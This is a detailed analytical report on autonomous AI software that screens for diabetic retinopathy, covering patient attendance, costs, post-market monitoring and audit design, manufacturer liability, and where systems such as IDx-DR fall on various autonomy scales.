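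Still, the table shows how much the benefit of accuracy depends on attendance. When only 22% of patients attend, replacing the existing software with a perfect test would get three more people to an eye clinic. Keeping the software and raising attendance to 64% would get 37 more there. A clinic that can afford either a slightly better algorithm or someone to book appointments should probably choose the person to book appointments.

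### Specialist workload and cost

More completed referrals mean more work for eye clinics, unless the software also takes some work away. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (2023) tested whether it could do so in a specialist clinic in Bangladesh. Across 105 randomly assigned clinic days, the clinic used diagnoses from an FDA-authorized autonomous system for its patients with diabetes on 51 days (494 patients) and did not on the other 54 (499 patients).

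The clinic completed 1.59 patient encounters per specialist hour with AI and 1.14 without it. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 13 patients instead of 9. The confidence intervals, 1.37 to 1.80 and 1.02 to 1.25, don't overlap. Abràmoff was the first author of this study too.

The trial measured how many patients a clinic could handle per specialist hour, not whether those patients did better. This measure leaves out the time of the people who operate the camera. The patients had also already reached a specialist clinic, whereas in American primary care the software tests many people who would otherwise not have seen an eye doctor that year, so each referral may add to the specialist's work.

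Mass General Brigham's 20 clinics performed just over 4,000 examinations. The software could read 72% of them, which left about 1,120 patients without a result. If the 18% positive rate applies to the readable examinations, about 520 patients had a positive result. More than twice as many patients would then need another test or an eye examination because of unreadable photographs than because of detected disease.

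The savings are clearer in a program that already pays people to read every photograph than in an American clinic that has never offered photographic screening and so has no reading work to save. Ansari and colleagues describe a Spanish study of more than 42,000 patients, in which family doctors had been doing the first reading. When the NaIA-RD software worked autonomously, it cut clinicians' workload more than fourfold without missing any sight-threatening retinopathy.

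Software might also reduce workload by deciding how often each patient needs screening. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulation with DeepDR Plus, which predicts how soon retinopathy will get worse. In the simulation, the average screening interval rose from 12 months to about 32, which delayed detection of vision-threatening disease in 0.18% of participants. In practice, patients might forget an appointment almost three years away.

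It is less clear whether autonomous screening saves money. Leigh and colleagues note that economic studies generally find AI screening cost-effective, but that the studies' models lack real data on important inputs, including how many patients attend follow-up.

The testing cost for each person with mtmDR who reaches an eye clinician depends heavily on how many referred patients attend. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients at the Medicare rate of $45.36, 10% have mtmDR, and all the photographs are readable. The tests cost $45,360, or about $810 for each person with mtmDR who reaches an eye clinician if 64% of referred patients attend, and about $2,360 if 22% attend. Neither figure includes the eye examinations, the treatment, or the staff time needed to get patients to attend. At 64% attendance, about 60 people with false-positive results would also come for an examination.

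### Effects on vision

None of the four trials measured whether patients kept more of their sight. The Tanzanian protocol called for recording which treatments patients received, but Cleland and colleagues warned that the trial was too small to test for an effect on treatment or vision. In an August 2026 review of the field, Zhang and colleagues say that researchers still need prospective trials of whether AI-guided decisions preserve vision.

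The pivotal trial of IDx-DR tested the system against disease severity on the ETDRS scale. This is a good reference standard because severity helps predict who will lose vision, but IDx didn't follow the participants to see whose sight got worse, or whether screening prevented it. Wolf and colleagues write that the trial used "a prognostic standard, i.e., patient outcome", which could give the impression that it did measure these outcomes.

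The case that screening protects vision is therefore indirect. Treatment works, and patients can get it only if someone finds the disease. Cleland and colleagues also point to the United Kingdom, where diabetic retinopathy stopped being the leading cause of blindness in working-age people after the national screening program began. This is encouraging evidence for organized screening with human graders, though better diabetes care may have contributed to the change.

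A rough calculation shows why nobody has run a trial on vision loss. About 2% of the participants analyzed in the IDx-DR trial had proliferative retinopathy, or 20 in every 1,000 people screened. Suppose the software flags all 20, and treatment lowers the risk of severe vision loss from 15.9% to 6.4%, as in the older laser trial. If 64% of them attend and accept treatment, about 2.0 people per 1,000 still suffer severe vision loss. If only 22% do, the figure is about 2.8, a difference of less than one person per 1,000 screened.

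A trial would need nearly 60,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The calculation counts one eye at risk per person and leaves out the treatment of macular edema, so it may understate the benefit. But a typical clinic probably has less proliferative disease than the IDx-DR trial did.

Researchers can instead use models to compare policies that would take years to test. In 2023, some of the ACCESS researchers published a policy model of how well AI screening prevents vision loss from diabetes. The results of such a model depend on the attendance rate that researchers assume. If they assumed that every referred patient attends, but only 64% did, as in ACCESS, the model would overstate the number of patients who get care by more than half.

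## Monitoring and liability when no one reviews each case

When no clinician reviews each result, clinics and manufacturers rely on other safeguards to catch errors, and US rules require only some of them.

### What replaces the human reader

| Safeguard | Errors it can catch | Required in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic quality check on every examination | Unreadable photographs, before there is a result | Built into the authorized products |
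| Protocol that limits software changes | Updates that make the software less accurate | Yes |
| Complaint files and incident reports | Errors that somebody notices | Yes |
| Regular audit of a sample of cases | Errors that nobody has noticed | No |

The change protocol keeps the software close to the version the FDA reviewed. RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II* lists new clearances for IDx-DR v2.3 and EyeArt v2.2.0, which are examples of the protocol in use.

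The manufacturer makes the first judgment about whether a change is large enough to need a submission. The FDA's public summary of IDx-DR mentions a protocol for this but doesn't give the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how many smaller changes clinics have received.

Software that never changes can still become less accurate if the cameras or the patients change. In *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021) point out that the same code can also give slightly different numerical results on different cloud hardware. They add that a clinician sees perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 different patients in a career, while one algorithm could read the photographs of hundreds of millions, so a single flaw can harm far more people.

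The FDA's clearance letter for AEYE-DS refers the company to the federal rules on quality systems and adverse events. Those rules require manufacturers to investigate complaints and to notify the FDA if they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but physicians' offices, where these devices are meant to be used, do not.

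In *The Insight Series* (2026), published by AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, a Digital Diagnostics executive says FDA clearance requires "ongoing monitoring". That requirement covers complaints and incidents, but not accuracy.

### Why missed cases stay hidden

An eye doctor will usually discover a false positive if the patient attends the referral, but a false negative leads to no referral. In its LumineticsCore leaflet, Digital Diagnostics (2025) advises rechecking patients who test negative after a year. The company warns in its *Indications for Use* that the system "will miss retinopathy in some cases", but the clinic cannot tell which ones. Hanhart and colleagues estimate that 85–90% of screened patients may test negative and never meet a retinal specialist through the program.

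If the software flags the patient a year later, the disease may be new, or the software may have missed it the first time. Someone would have to check the old photographs to tell which. If the patient instead notices blurred vision and goes to an eye doctor, that doctor may not know about the earlier test or think to report a possible miss.

Patients and eye doctors notice false alarms much more easily than missed cases, so complaints to the manufacturer overrepresent false alarms. If the manufacturer responded by raising the cut-off for a positive result, the system would miss more disease.

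A Spanish program gets some information about what its software misses because family doctors also look at the photographs. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports that, of 22,962 cases screened from 2020 to 2023, the doctors referred 180 that the NaIA-RD software had not recommended for referral. Second-level graders found no apparent retinopathy in 150 of them, mild disease in 12 and moderate disease in 2. They graded one as severe, but an ophthalmologist who reviewed its images found no signs of retinopathy.

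These results are reassuring about the cases the doctors questioned, but they don't show how often the software and the family doctor both missed the disease.

### How large an audit has to be

To find missed cases, an auditor would draw a random sample of cleared patients and invite them back within a few weeks, before much new disease could develop. Each would have a dilated examination and an OCT scan, and the graders would not know why the patient was there. The miss rate is the share of these patients who have mtmDR, which is 1 minus the negative predictive value.

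With IDx-DR's accuracy in its trial and a 10% prevalence of mtmDR, the miss rate would be about 1.5%. To estimate a miss rate *m* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *m* × (1 − *m*) / *d*²

patients:

| True miss rate | Within 1 percentage point | Within half a percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 380 | 1,520 |
| 1.5% | 570 | 2,270 |
| 2% | 750 | 3,010 |

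A margin of error of a full percentage point is too wide to be useful. At 10% prevalence and IDx-DR's specificity, an increase in the miss rate among cleared patients from 1% to 2% corresponds to a drop in sensitivity from about 92% to about 84%. A useful audit therefore needs roughly 1,500 to 3,000 cleared patients. If an auditor examined only 400 and found six misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 3.2%.

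Few clinics could detect a change in the miss rate on their own. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% between two years would require re-examining about 2,300 patients with negative results in each year. The 4,000 or so examinations at Mass General Brigham probably produced about 2,360 negative results, so a useful audit would have to re-examine nearly all of those patients. A manufacturer could pool patients from many clinics, but a good average could hide one clinic with a faulty camera.

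Having people regrade the stored photographs would be cheaper. AEYE Health gives the average payment for remote reading as $17 to $18, so regrading 2,300 cases would cost about $40,000. Regrading would find many reading errors, but not disease outside the photographed area or macular edema that shows only on OCT.

Another way to save money is to concentrate on patients who scored just below the cut-off. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* suggests that programs consider having people review these borderline negatives. An audit could also sample them more heavily and correct for the oversampling when calculating the overall miss rate. The manufacturer would have to supply the scores.

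### What monitoring has found so far

The best published audit is of ARDA in India. ARDA is Google's system, which has European approval but no FDA authorization. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes drawing about 400 images at random each quarter. The analysis covers 4,537 patients screened at 45 sites between 2019 and mid-2023. Three ophthalmologists graded each image and had to reach a consensus.

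ARDA had graded 2,916 of these patients as having no or mild retinopathy, so the audit was about as large as the calculation above requires. The ophthalmologists found severe or proliferative retinopathy in 146 patients, and ARDA had marked all of them for referral. It had graded four of them as only moderate, which was still enough for a referral.

ARDA missed none of the 146 cases, but the true share missed could still be as high as about 2.5%. When the researchers also counted macular edema, ARDA failed to refer 3.7% of the sight-threatening cases. The ophthalmologists worked from the same kind of flat photograph as the software, so they could have missed edema too. Several of the researchers worked for Google or its sister company Verily, which developed the system.

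Brant and colleagues believe this was the first large report of its kind for any approved AI device in ophthalmology, and they urge other companies to publish similar data. No comparable audit of an FDA-authorized system appears to have followed. *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reviews the charts of 225 patients who had the LumineticsCore test at a New Orleans hospital, far too few to measure a miss rate of 1% or 2%. A chart review also can't reveal a missed case unless the patient later had an eye examination.

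As of May 2026, the FDA's *TPLC* database, which combines clearances, incident reports and recalls, listed one adverse-event report and no recalls for this device type. The report, from 2025, is coded "glaucoma" and "intraocular pressure increased". The patient may have had glaucoma that the software wasn't designed to detect, or a reaction to dilating drops. The entry doesn't identify the product involved, and a report isn't proof that the device caused the problem.

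A single report is weak evidence of safety. At the 2023 testing rate, American clinics performed at most about 18,000 AI tests a year. If 10% of those patients had mtmDR and the software was as sensitive as IDx-DR was in its trial, it would have missed about 230 people a year. Most wouldn't have suffered a serious injury, so nobody would have had to report those misses. If one did lose vision, someone would have to connect the loss to an earlier negative result before it could be reported.

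### The argument for manufacturer liability

In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, Abràmoff, Tobey and Char (2020) include accountability for medical liability among their rules for evaluating autonomous systems. Their definition of an autonomous system also requires its creator to assume medical liability.

Abràmoff's position is that the manufacturer of autonomous screening software is liable, mainly because a family doctor can't realistically check the software's reading. With assistive software, a clinician can evaluate the output independently and therefore remains liable. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, notes that Abràmoff holds the manufacturer liable only if the clinic used the device properly and according to its label.

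The position could cost Abràmoff's company money, but it also makes the product easier to sell to doctors who fear lawsuits. Tobey worked for the law firm DLA Piper.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, agrees. Under its policy, reprinted in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), developers of autonomous systems "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses. They should also carry insurance and put the commitment in their contracts. The AMA reasons that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it.

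Another AMA policy fits less well with autonomous screening. Under that policy, medical decisions should, with few exceptions, have a human in the loop who could provide the same service without AI. Most family doctors could not grade retinal photographs, so autonomous screening would have to be one of the exceptions.

AMA policy isn't law, so liability depends heavily on what manufacturers agree to. Hanhart and colleagues report that the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors, while most AI vendors disclaim it. The value of that commitment depends on the contract's terms. Saenz, Harned and colleagues, including Abràmoff, note in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023) that AI companies may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital, or require the hospital to cover harm caused by its own staff.

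A contract of this kind can settle whether the clinic or the company pays. It doesn't prevent an injured patient from suing the doctor.

### Three ways a patient could lose sight

The case for manufacturer liability is strongest when the software misses severe retinopathy in a patient who fits the label and whose photographs are good. This is because the clinic did everything right and could not have caught the mistake.

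Without a contractual commitment, a patient could still find it hard to win in court. Software with a sensitivity of 87% misses about one case in eight even when it performs as the FDA expected, so one miss doesn't prove that the product was defective or that the company was negligent. The patient would also have to show that earlier treatment would have saved the lost vision.

If the software accepts a poor photograph, the clinic can argue that its assistant had only a few hours of training and that the software was supposed to check the photograph. The manufacturer can argue that the clinic didn't use the device properly, because the instructions on the label say not to submit poor-quality images.

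The manufacturer seems the better candidate for liability, since it designed the quality check and invites clinics to rely on it. In the Danish study, some staff relied on the software this way, and it rejected nothing. But if an assistant ignored a visibly dirty lens for weeks, the clinic would share the blame. The stored photographs and IDx-DR's log of each transaction could help establish what happened.

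If the software correctly flags a patient but the clinic never sends the referral, the clinic is responsible. In the AdvaMed interview, Digital Diagnostics says the clinician should explain the finding and make the referral. If a technical fault kept the result out of the patient's record, the manufacturer or whoever connected the systems could be responsible instead.

Manufacturer liability therefore covers the reading much better than the rest of the visit. The company's promise to cover diagnostic errors doesn't help a patient whose clinic loses the referral.

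### Objections, and the law in 2025 and 2026

One objection is that manufacturer liability could make doctors careless, but they still have duties that the software can't take over. A doctor who relies on a negative result to send home a patient with new floaters has made a separate mistake, regardless of the software's contract.

Saenz and colleagues describe eight legal scenarios. Scholars expected the doctor to face liability in only two of them, when the doctor ignores a correct recommendation for standard care, such as a needed referral, or follows a wrong recommendation for nonstandard care. In experiments, mock jurors often sided with the doctor who followed the wrong recommendation, so following well-tested software may be fairly safe legally. They caution that only real lawsuits will resolve the question.

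Doctors may also be held liable for errors they could not prevent, becoming what Hanhart and colleagues call "liability sinks". Suing the developer can be difficult. Stanford HAI (2024) examined 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software and found that traditional product-liability rules fit software poorly. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* adds that it is hard to prove what caused an injury when developers, clinics and clinicians were all involved.

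Manufacturers may also have a defense under federal law, which blocks state-law claims that would impose requirements "different from, or in addition to" the FDA's, as National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. This defense is generally weaker for devices with 510(k) clearance than for those with full premarket approval, because the Supreme Court held in 1996 that a finding of equivalence doesn't by itself block such claims. It is unclear how the defense would apply to the special controls for retinal software.

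No court appears to have ruled on retinopathy missed by an autonomous system, but AJMC (2026) reports that physicians are often held responsible in malpractice cases involving AI. Recent legislation mostly concerns other uses of AI. AJMC also reports that Oregon has barred AI from using titles such as "nurse" and that Illinois has restricted AI therapy. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 concerns whether AI could prescribe drugs. By contrast, a resolution submitted to an AMA section in March 2026 asks the AMA to draft model laws against substituting AI for physicians in prescribing or managing care.

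A federal anti-discrimination rule requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms, according to the American Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*. The AMA opposed this new liability for physicians. The rule may require a clinic to consider whether its screening software works equally well for different ethnic groups, even if the manufacturer has accepted liability for wrong readings. Few clinics have enough patients to measure this themselves.

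Some writers prefer shared liability to making the manufacturer solely liable. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* favors strict liability shared among the parties, so that an injured patient wouldn't have to prove which one was careless. This would help most in the case of the poor photograph, where the clinic and the manufacturer can each blame the other. But a clinic might have to help pay for a wrong reading it had no way to detect.

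## Where these systems fall on autonomy ladders

IDx-DR rates anywhere from the highest level of autonomy to the lowest, depending on the scale. Some scales rank software by who reads the photographs, some by who carries out the next step, and others by how many situations the software can handle.

### The billing taxonomy

The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes that American clinics use to bill for medical services. Since January 2022, the code set has included a taxonomy of medical software, now called Appendix S, as *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (2022) explains. The 2025 edition, AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), has three categories:

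- Assistive software detects clinically relevant data but doesn't analyze it or draw conclusions.
- Augmentative software analyzes or measures the data, and a physician still interprets the output.
- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches its own conclusions without a physician taking part at the time.

The AMA's example of an autonomous service is retinal imaging under code 92229, which covers IDx-DR and similar tests. The service qualifies even though a person takes the photographs, because under the AMA's definition the algorithm's work "may or may not include" acquiring the data.

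The autonomous category has three levels. The right-hand column shows what each level would mean for a patient with a positive retinal result. The examples for Levels II and III are hypothetical.

| Level | What the software does | After a positive retinal result |
|---|---|---|
| I | Offers a diagnosis or management options, which a physician must act on | The clinic receives the result and decides whether to refer the patient |
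| II | Starts the next step, but gives the physician a chance to override it | The software prepares a referral and alerts the doctor, who can cancel it |
| III | Starts management, which continues unless a physician objects | The software books the eye appointment |

The 2025 edition doesn't assign retinal imaging to a level, but only Level I fits, because IDx-DR recommends a referral and does nothing more. The AMA's best-known example of autonomy is therefore at the lowest level of the autonomous category.

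A clinic could probably make the combined system resemble Level II without changing the algorithm, by programming its record system to send a referral after every positive result unless a doctor canceled it. This wouldn't make the readings more accurate, but it might help patients more than a better algorithm would, because so many referrals are currently never completed.

The taxonomy makes more sense as a billing tool than as a measure of how capable software is. In *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services*, Robeznieks reports that Richard Frank, a member of the AMA panel that maintains the codes, said a code's function is to describe the physician's work. On that reading, "autonomous" means that the service includes no interpretation by a physician. Frank also said that autonomous devices would remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician".

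When a family doctor receives a positive result, that judgment is about what to do next. Macquarie University's *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* notes that general practitioners can refer these patients without interpreting the photographs themselves. A doctor who knows the patient can reasonably make the referral more urgent, but usually cannot tell whether the software read the retina correctly.

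### The revision of May 2026

In May 2026, the panel accepted a revision of Appendix S that takes effect in January 2027, according to AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026). The revision keeps the three categories. AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* says that applicants had struggled most to distinguish assistive from augmentative software. The panel has now accepted 43 codes classified under the taxonomy, up from one in 2021, when it first discussed the taxonomy.

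The new text in AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sets a stricter standard for the output of autonomous software. Under the old definition, a conclusion could be just a likelihood of disease that helped someone else make a diagnosis. Now the output should establish a definitive diagnosis or recommend specific management, and at the higher levels the software also starts that management.

IDx-DR probably does not provide a "definitive diagnosis", since federal rules require its label to say that it provides a screening diagnosis only. But it does recommend that patients with a positive result see an eye specialist, which is specific management. Under the revised Level I, a physician uses judgment to implement or reject such a recommendation, so IDx-DR still seems to belong at that level.

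The recommendation to refer the patient now matters more, because the revised text classifies software as augmentative if it outputs a category without an independent interpretation or conclusion. A label of "more than mild" might count as augmentative on its own, but it is easier to defend as autonomous when it comes with advice to refer.

The revision also calls it essential for autonomous software to report its "derived parameters", which can be a score, an index or a classification. IDx-DR reports only whether the patient's score is above or below the cut-off, without showing the score. That probably satisfies the requirement, because a classification counts. If the panel wanted the underlying value reported, the manufacturer would have to show clinics the score.

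### Scales that grade the decision

A telehealth guideline specifically for retinopathy software has three levels: no autonomy, assistive and autonomous. The levels depend only on how much an expert oversees the diagnostic decision, and the guideline doesn't cover patient recruitment or referral. It classifies the first system the FDA authorized as autonomous, the top level. Abràmoff, the founder of IDx, co-wrote the guideline.

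This criterion is clear and separates the reading from the rest of the visit, but it gives a clinic very little information. RetinaLyze, which accepted every photograph in the Danish study, would be on the same rung as IDx-DR if patients got its results without review. The guideline deals with this by describing accuracy, intended use and design separately. It reports no empirical basis for calling any one combination of autonomy and accuracy better than another.

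Researchers at Macquarie University developed a broader scale for medical devices that use machine learning. A presentation of the scale at the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2022) divides 49 devices into 12 that provide information, 23 that assist a clinician's decision and 14 that make a decision. IDx-DR is the presentation's example of a device that "decides in place of human expert".

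Most of the other devices in that group are triage programs. They decide which scans may show an emergency, such as a stroke, and flag them so that a specialist looks at them sooner. A specialist still reads the scan. With IDx-DR, a negative result may be the only reading the patient's retina gets that year.

Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, put stroke-detection software at level 1 of 4 on their own scale because it only supports the clinicians' decision. So the same kind of program can be at the top of one ladder and one step above "no AI" on another. The two teams are grading different decisions, so they may still agree about what the software does.

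### Scales that grade backup and scope

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak (2020) proposed a five-level model based on risk. *Defining autonomy in medical AI* presents it as a guide for regulation and clinical evaluation. A system's level depends on who monitors events and responds to them, whether a person is available as a backup, and how narrow a range of medical fields, health systems and patient populations it covers. At level 3, a clinician can still step in as the backup. A level 5 system could work on its own in any medical setting, which Bitterman and colleagues thought unlikely to happen safely in the near term.

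IDx-DR seems to be at level 3 for patients whose photographs it can't read, because it has a human backup in those cases. For other patients it seems closer to level 4, because nobody is standing by to correct a wrong result. It isn't at level 5, because it looks for one disease in a limited group of patients.

*Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* (Wellnhofer, 2022) cites this same model but calls IDx-DR "full automation", the most advanced level. The label fits the reading of the photographs, which has no human oversight, but the system is allowed to do too little to meet the model's condition about scope.

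The scale by Festor and colleagues runs from 0 to 4 and asks who makes the final decision:

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person, without AI |
| 1 | A person, who can see the AI's suggestion |
| 2 | The AI acts under constant human oversight, and the person remains responsible |
| 3 | The AI, which can call on a human backup |
| 4 | The AI, with no human backup |

IDx-DR fits level 3 for deciding whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy, but level 1 for deciding whether to refer the patient, because the doctor makes that decision after seeing the software's recommendation. Festor and colleagues say that a system's level makes sense only for a particular task and environment.

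Level 3 only loosely describes even the reading. Festor and colleagues require a level 3 system to detect when its output may be wrong and signal for help. IDx-DR does this when a photograph is poor, but not when a retina is hard to classify. A patient whose score is just below the cut-off gets the same "not detected" result as a patient with a healthy retina, with no indication that the score was close.

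*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) grades systems by how much of the clinical workflow they handle. At the top level, a system checks image quality, makes the diagnosis, writes the report and schedules follow-up, while people handle the exceptions. According to the paper, no current system fully achieves this.

IDx-DR does everything on that list except schedule the follow-up. It doesn't fit the level below either, because there a clinician reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and the family doctor doesn't review IDx-DR's reading. The scale is also meant for agents, software that plans its own steps and uses other programs as tools. IDx-DR does neither, and follows the same fixed procedure for every patient.

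*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* rates software from A0 to A3 by what it does in other computer systems. Software at A0 only makes suggestions. IDx-DR would be at A0, since it doesn't order or book anything. A hypothetical program that diagnosed every known disease without error but only printed its findings would also be at A0.

The meaning of "full" is also unclear in law. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, describes full automation in medicine as "still not entirely possible", six years after the FDA authorized IDx-DR. Her examples of what it might look like include surgical robots and self-adjusting insulin systems, both of which act on the patient's body. But her definition requires only that the system alone makes the choices, and IDx-DR arguably meets it already if the choice is between "detected" and "not detected".

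Van Kolfschooten calls a system partially automated if it asks for human input in certain cases. Stanford's arrangement, in which specialists read the photographs that IDx-DR rejected, fits this description better. A clinic can therefore change a system's category by adding a person, without changing the software.

### The placements together

"Inferred" in the last column marks a placement worked out from the scale's definitions. The others come from the named source.

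| Scale | Criterion | Where IDx-DR falls | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMA, 2025 categories | Whether a physician must interpret the output | Autonomous, the highest of 3 | Source, for code 92229 |
| AMA, 2025 autonomous levels | Who puts the recommendation into effect | Level I, the lowest of 3 | Inferred |
| AMA, 2026 revision | The same, with stricter rules about the output | Autonomous, Level I | Inferred |
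| Telehealth guideline | Expert oversight of the diagnosis | Autonomous, the highest of 3 | Source |
| Macquarie scale | Whether the device or the clinician decides | Decides, the highest of 3 | IMDRF |
| Bitterman, Aerts and Mak | Monitoring, backup and scope | Level 3 or 4 of 5 | Inferred |
| The same model, as Wellnhofer applies it | Level of automation | Full automation | Wellnhofer |
| Festor and colleagues | Who makes the final decision, and with what backup | Level 3 of 4 for the result, level 1 for the referral | Inferred |
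| Zhu and colleagues | How much of the workflow the system handles | Between levels 2 and 3 of 3 | Inferred |
| Van Kolfschooten | Whether people take part in the decision | Fully automated for the result alone | Inferred |
| *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* | Actions in other computer systems | A0, the lowest of 4 | Inferred |

IDx-DR ranks high on scales based on whether a human reviews its reading, and low on scales based on whether the system acts on the result. These scales could all be right, but it is a mistake to read "autonomous" in the AMA's categories as the top of a scale like Zhu's.

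EyeArt and AEYE-DS would sit at about the same levels on these ladders. EyeArt also reports a separate result for vision-threatening disease, which gives the clinic more information, but someone still has to act on it.

### Two questions from the driving scale

Several medical scales borrow from the six-level scale for automated driving. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, explains one of the driving scale's central ideas, the operational design domain. This is the set of conditions in which the automation is meant to work. A clinic can ask whether IDx-DR is confined to a defined domain, and who takes over when it can't continue, without giving it a driving level.

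IDx-DR's label defines a narrow domain for its use. A car that may drive itself only on certain roads can use its position to check whether it is on one of them. IDx-DR can't determine from a photograph whether a patient fits the label, so clinic staff have to make sure it is used only on patients who do.

When IDx-DR can't give a result, an eye doctor is supposed to take over. The eye doctor may not see the patient for weeks, whereas a driver may have seconds to take over from an automated car. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for this delay to be acceptable, but a patient who misses the appointment has no backup.

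### The six steps of a visit

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a way to describe a system without giving it a single rung. They separate automation into acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing what to do and doing it, and a system can be highly automated in one of these and not in another. Applied to a screening visit with IDx-DR, the model gives this picture:

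| Step | Main function | Who does it | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the patient | Acquiring information, then deciding whom to test | Clinic staff, sometimes with a record search | Low |
| 2. Take the photographs | Acquiring | Operator, with guidance from the software | Low |
| 3. Check their quality | Analyzing | Software, though the operator retakes poor pictures | High |
| 4. Read them | Analyzing | Software | High |
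| 5. Issue a result | Deciding | Software | High |
| 6. Act on it | Acting | Clinic staff, doctors and the patient | Low |

The system's middle steps are highly automated and its early and late steps are mostly manual, though the division is not entirely sharp. In step 2, the software tells the operator which pictures to retake, which is more help than an ordinary camera gives. In step 5, it determines whether the patient is over the threshold but only recommends the referral, so the decision about care is split between the software and the doctor.

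The percentage of steps automated is a poor measure of a visit's autonomy because it depends on how the visit is divided. Three automated steps out of six gives 50%, but someone else could divide the same visit into four steps or ten. The steps also require different amounts of training, since reading a retina takes years to learn and a new operator can learn to use the camera in a few hours. The software therefore replaces most of the expertise needed for the visit but a much smaller share of the clinic's staff time.

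Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do instead of just replacing them. In the Danish study, step 3 was supposed to have both a human and an automatic check, but some staff left it to the software, so sometimes neither check happened.

Two recent proposals would make such gaps easier to see. Shujaat recommends grading each task separately, because one device can have different levels of autonomy in different tasks. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of robots in clinical care, suggests reporting what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can continue without human input, and who has authority over it.

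A person, not a robot, operates the camera for IDx-DR. Once the software accepts the photographs, it works without human input until it issues a result, which can recommend a referral or another test in a year. A physician orders the test and has authority over the referral, while the manufacturer accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors. The label "autonomous" alone would not tell a clinic which staff it still needs.

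### Is that enough for "full"?

Critics can reasonably object that a system isn't fully autonomous if it depends on people before and after it makes a diagnosis. The software needs a suitable patient and usable photographs to produce a useful result, and even a correct result helps only if someone acts on it. The amount of human help also varies between clinics. At Stanford, more than a third of visits ended without a disease result from the software.

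Defenders can reply that ordering the test, taking the pictures and treating the patient were never the reader's job. The ophthalmologists in the Pennsylvania program did none of these things, but they were still fully responsible for the reading. Similarly, a pathologist doesn't usually choose the patient or take the biopsy.

The developers define autonomy by who makes the diagnosis. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* calls IDx-DR autonomous because the system makes the diagnosis without human oversight. Under this definition, people involved before or after the diagnosis do not affect whether a system counts as autonomous.

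The reply is a convincing defense of the word "autonomous", because software, like a human reader, can work independently while other people handle the rest of the visit. The case for "full" is weaker, since the software does only part of what a human reader can do.

Unlike a human grader, IDx-DR can't mention possible glaucoma, work with an incomplete set of photographs, or distinguish a patient barely over the threshold from one who needs treatment this week. It also can't recognize old laser scars or ask why a patient who has them is being screened, as a grader might.

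Some of this is a product decision. EyeArt already reports vision-threatening disease separately, and the German version of IDx-DR reported several grades of severity. Future versions could take over more of the reader's task. For the US version of IDx-DR, though, the reply shows only that the software can replace a reader for one yes-or-no question. Its defenders would have to compare it with everything a reader reports to show that it replaces the reader entirely.

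They would have an even harder time if the comparison were with an eye doctor who examines the patient in person, because taking a history and choosing further tests are part of that doctor's diagnosis. Whether people at the ends of the process count against full autonomy therefore depends on whose job the software is supposed to do. The argument about the reader's task works for a photographic screening program but not for ophthalmology as a whole.

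Calling these systems "autonomous" rather than "fully autonomous" would avoid much of the dispute. According to Wellnhofer, the FDA has described autonomous AI in radiology as software that automates "some portion" of the imaging workflow, and IDx-DR easily fits that description.

### Diagnoses that are urgent, open-ended or made only once

The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America have questioned whether IDx-DR is a good model for radiology. According to Wellnhofer, they argue that IDx-DR's output leads to a visit to an ophthalmologist and doesn't recommend treatment, while a wrong output in radiology could be much more dangerous. Radiologists have an interest in keeping humans reading scans, but the difference they describe is real and affects which lessons from retinopathy screening apply elsewhere.

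Some lessons from IDx-DR apply widely. It shows that newly trained staff can take images good enough for software to answer a narrow question, as long as the software can reject bad ones. Any similar test needs a study in the clinics that will use it, and the results must include the unreadable cases. IDx-DR is also encouraging for other slowly progressing diseases that doctors can define clearly and look for in a photograph.

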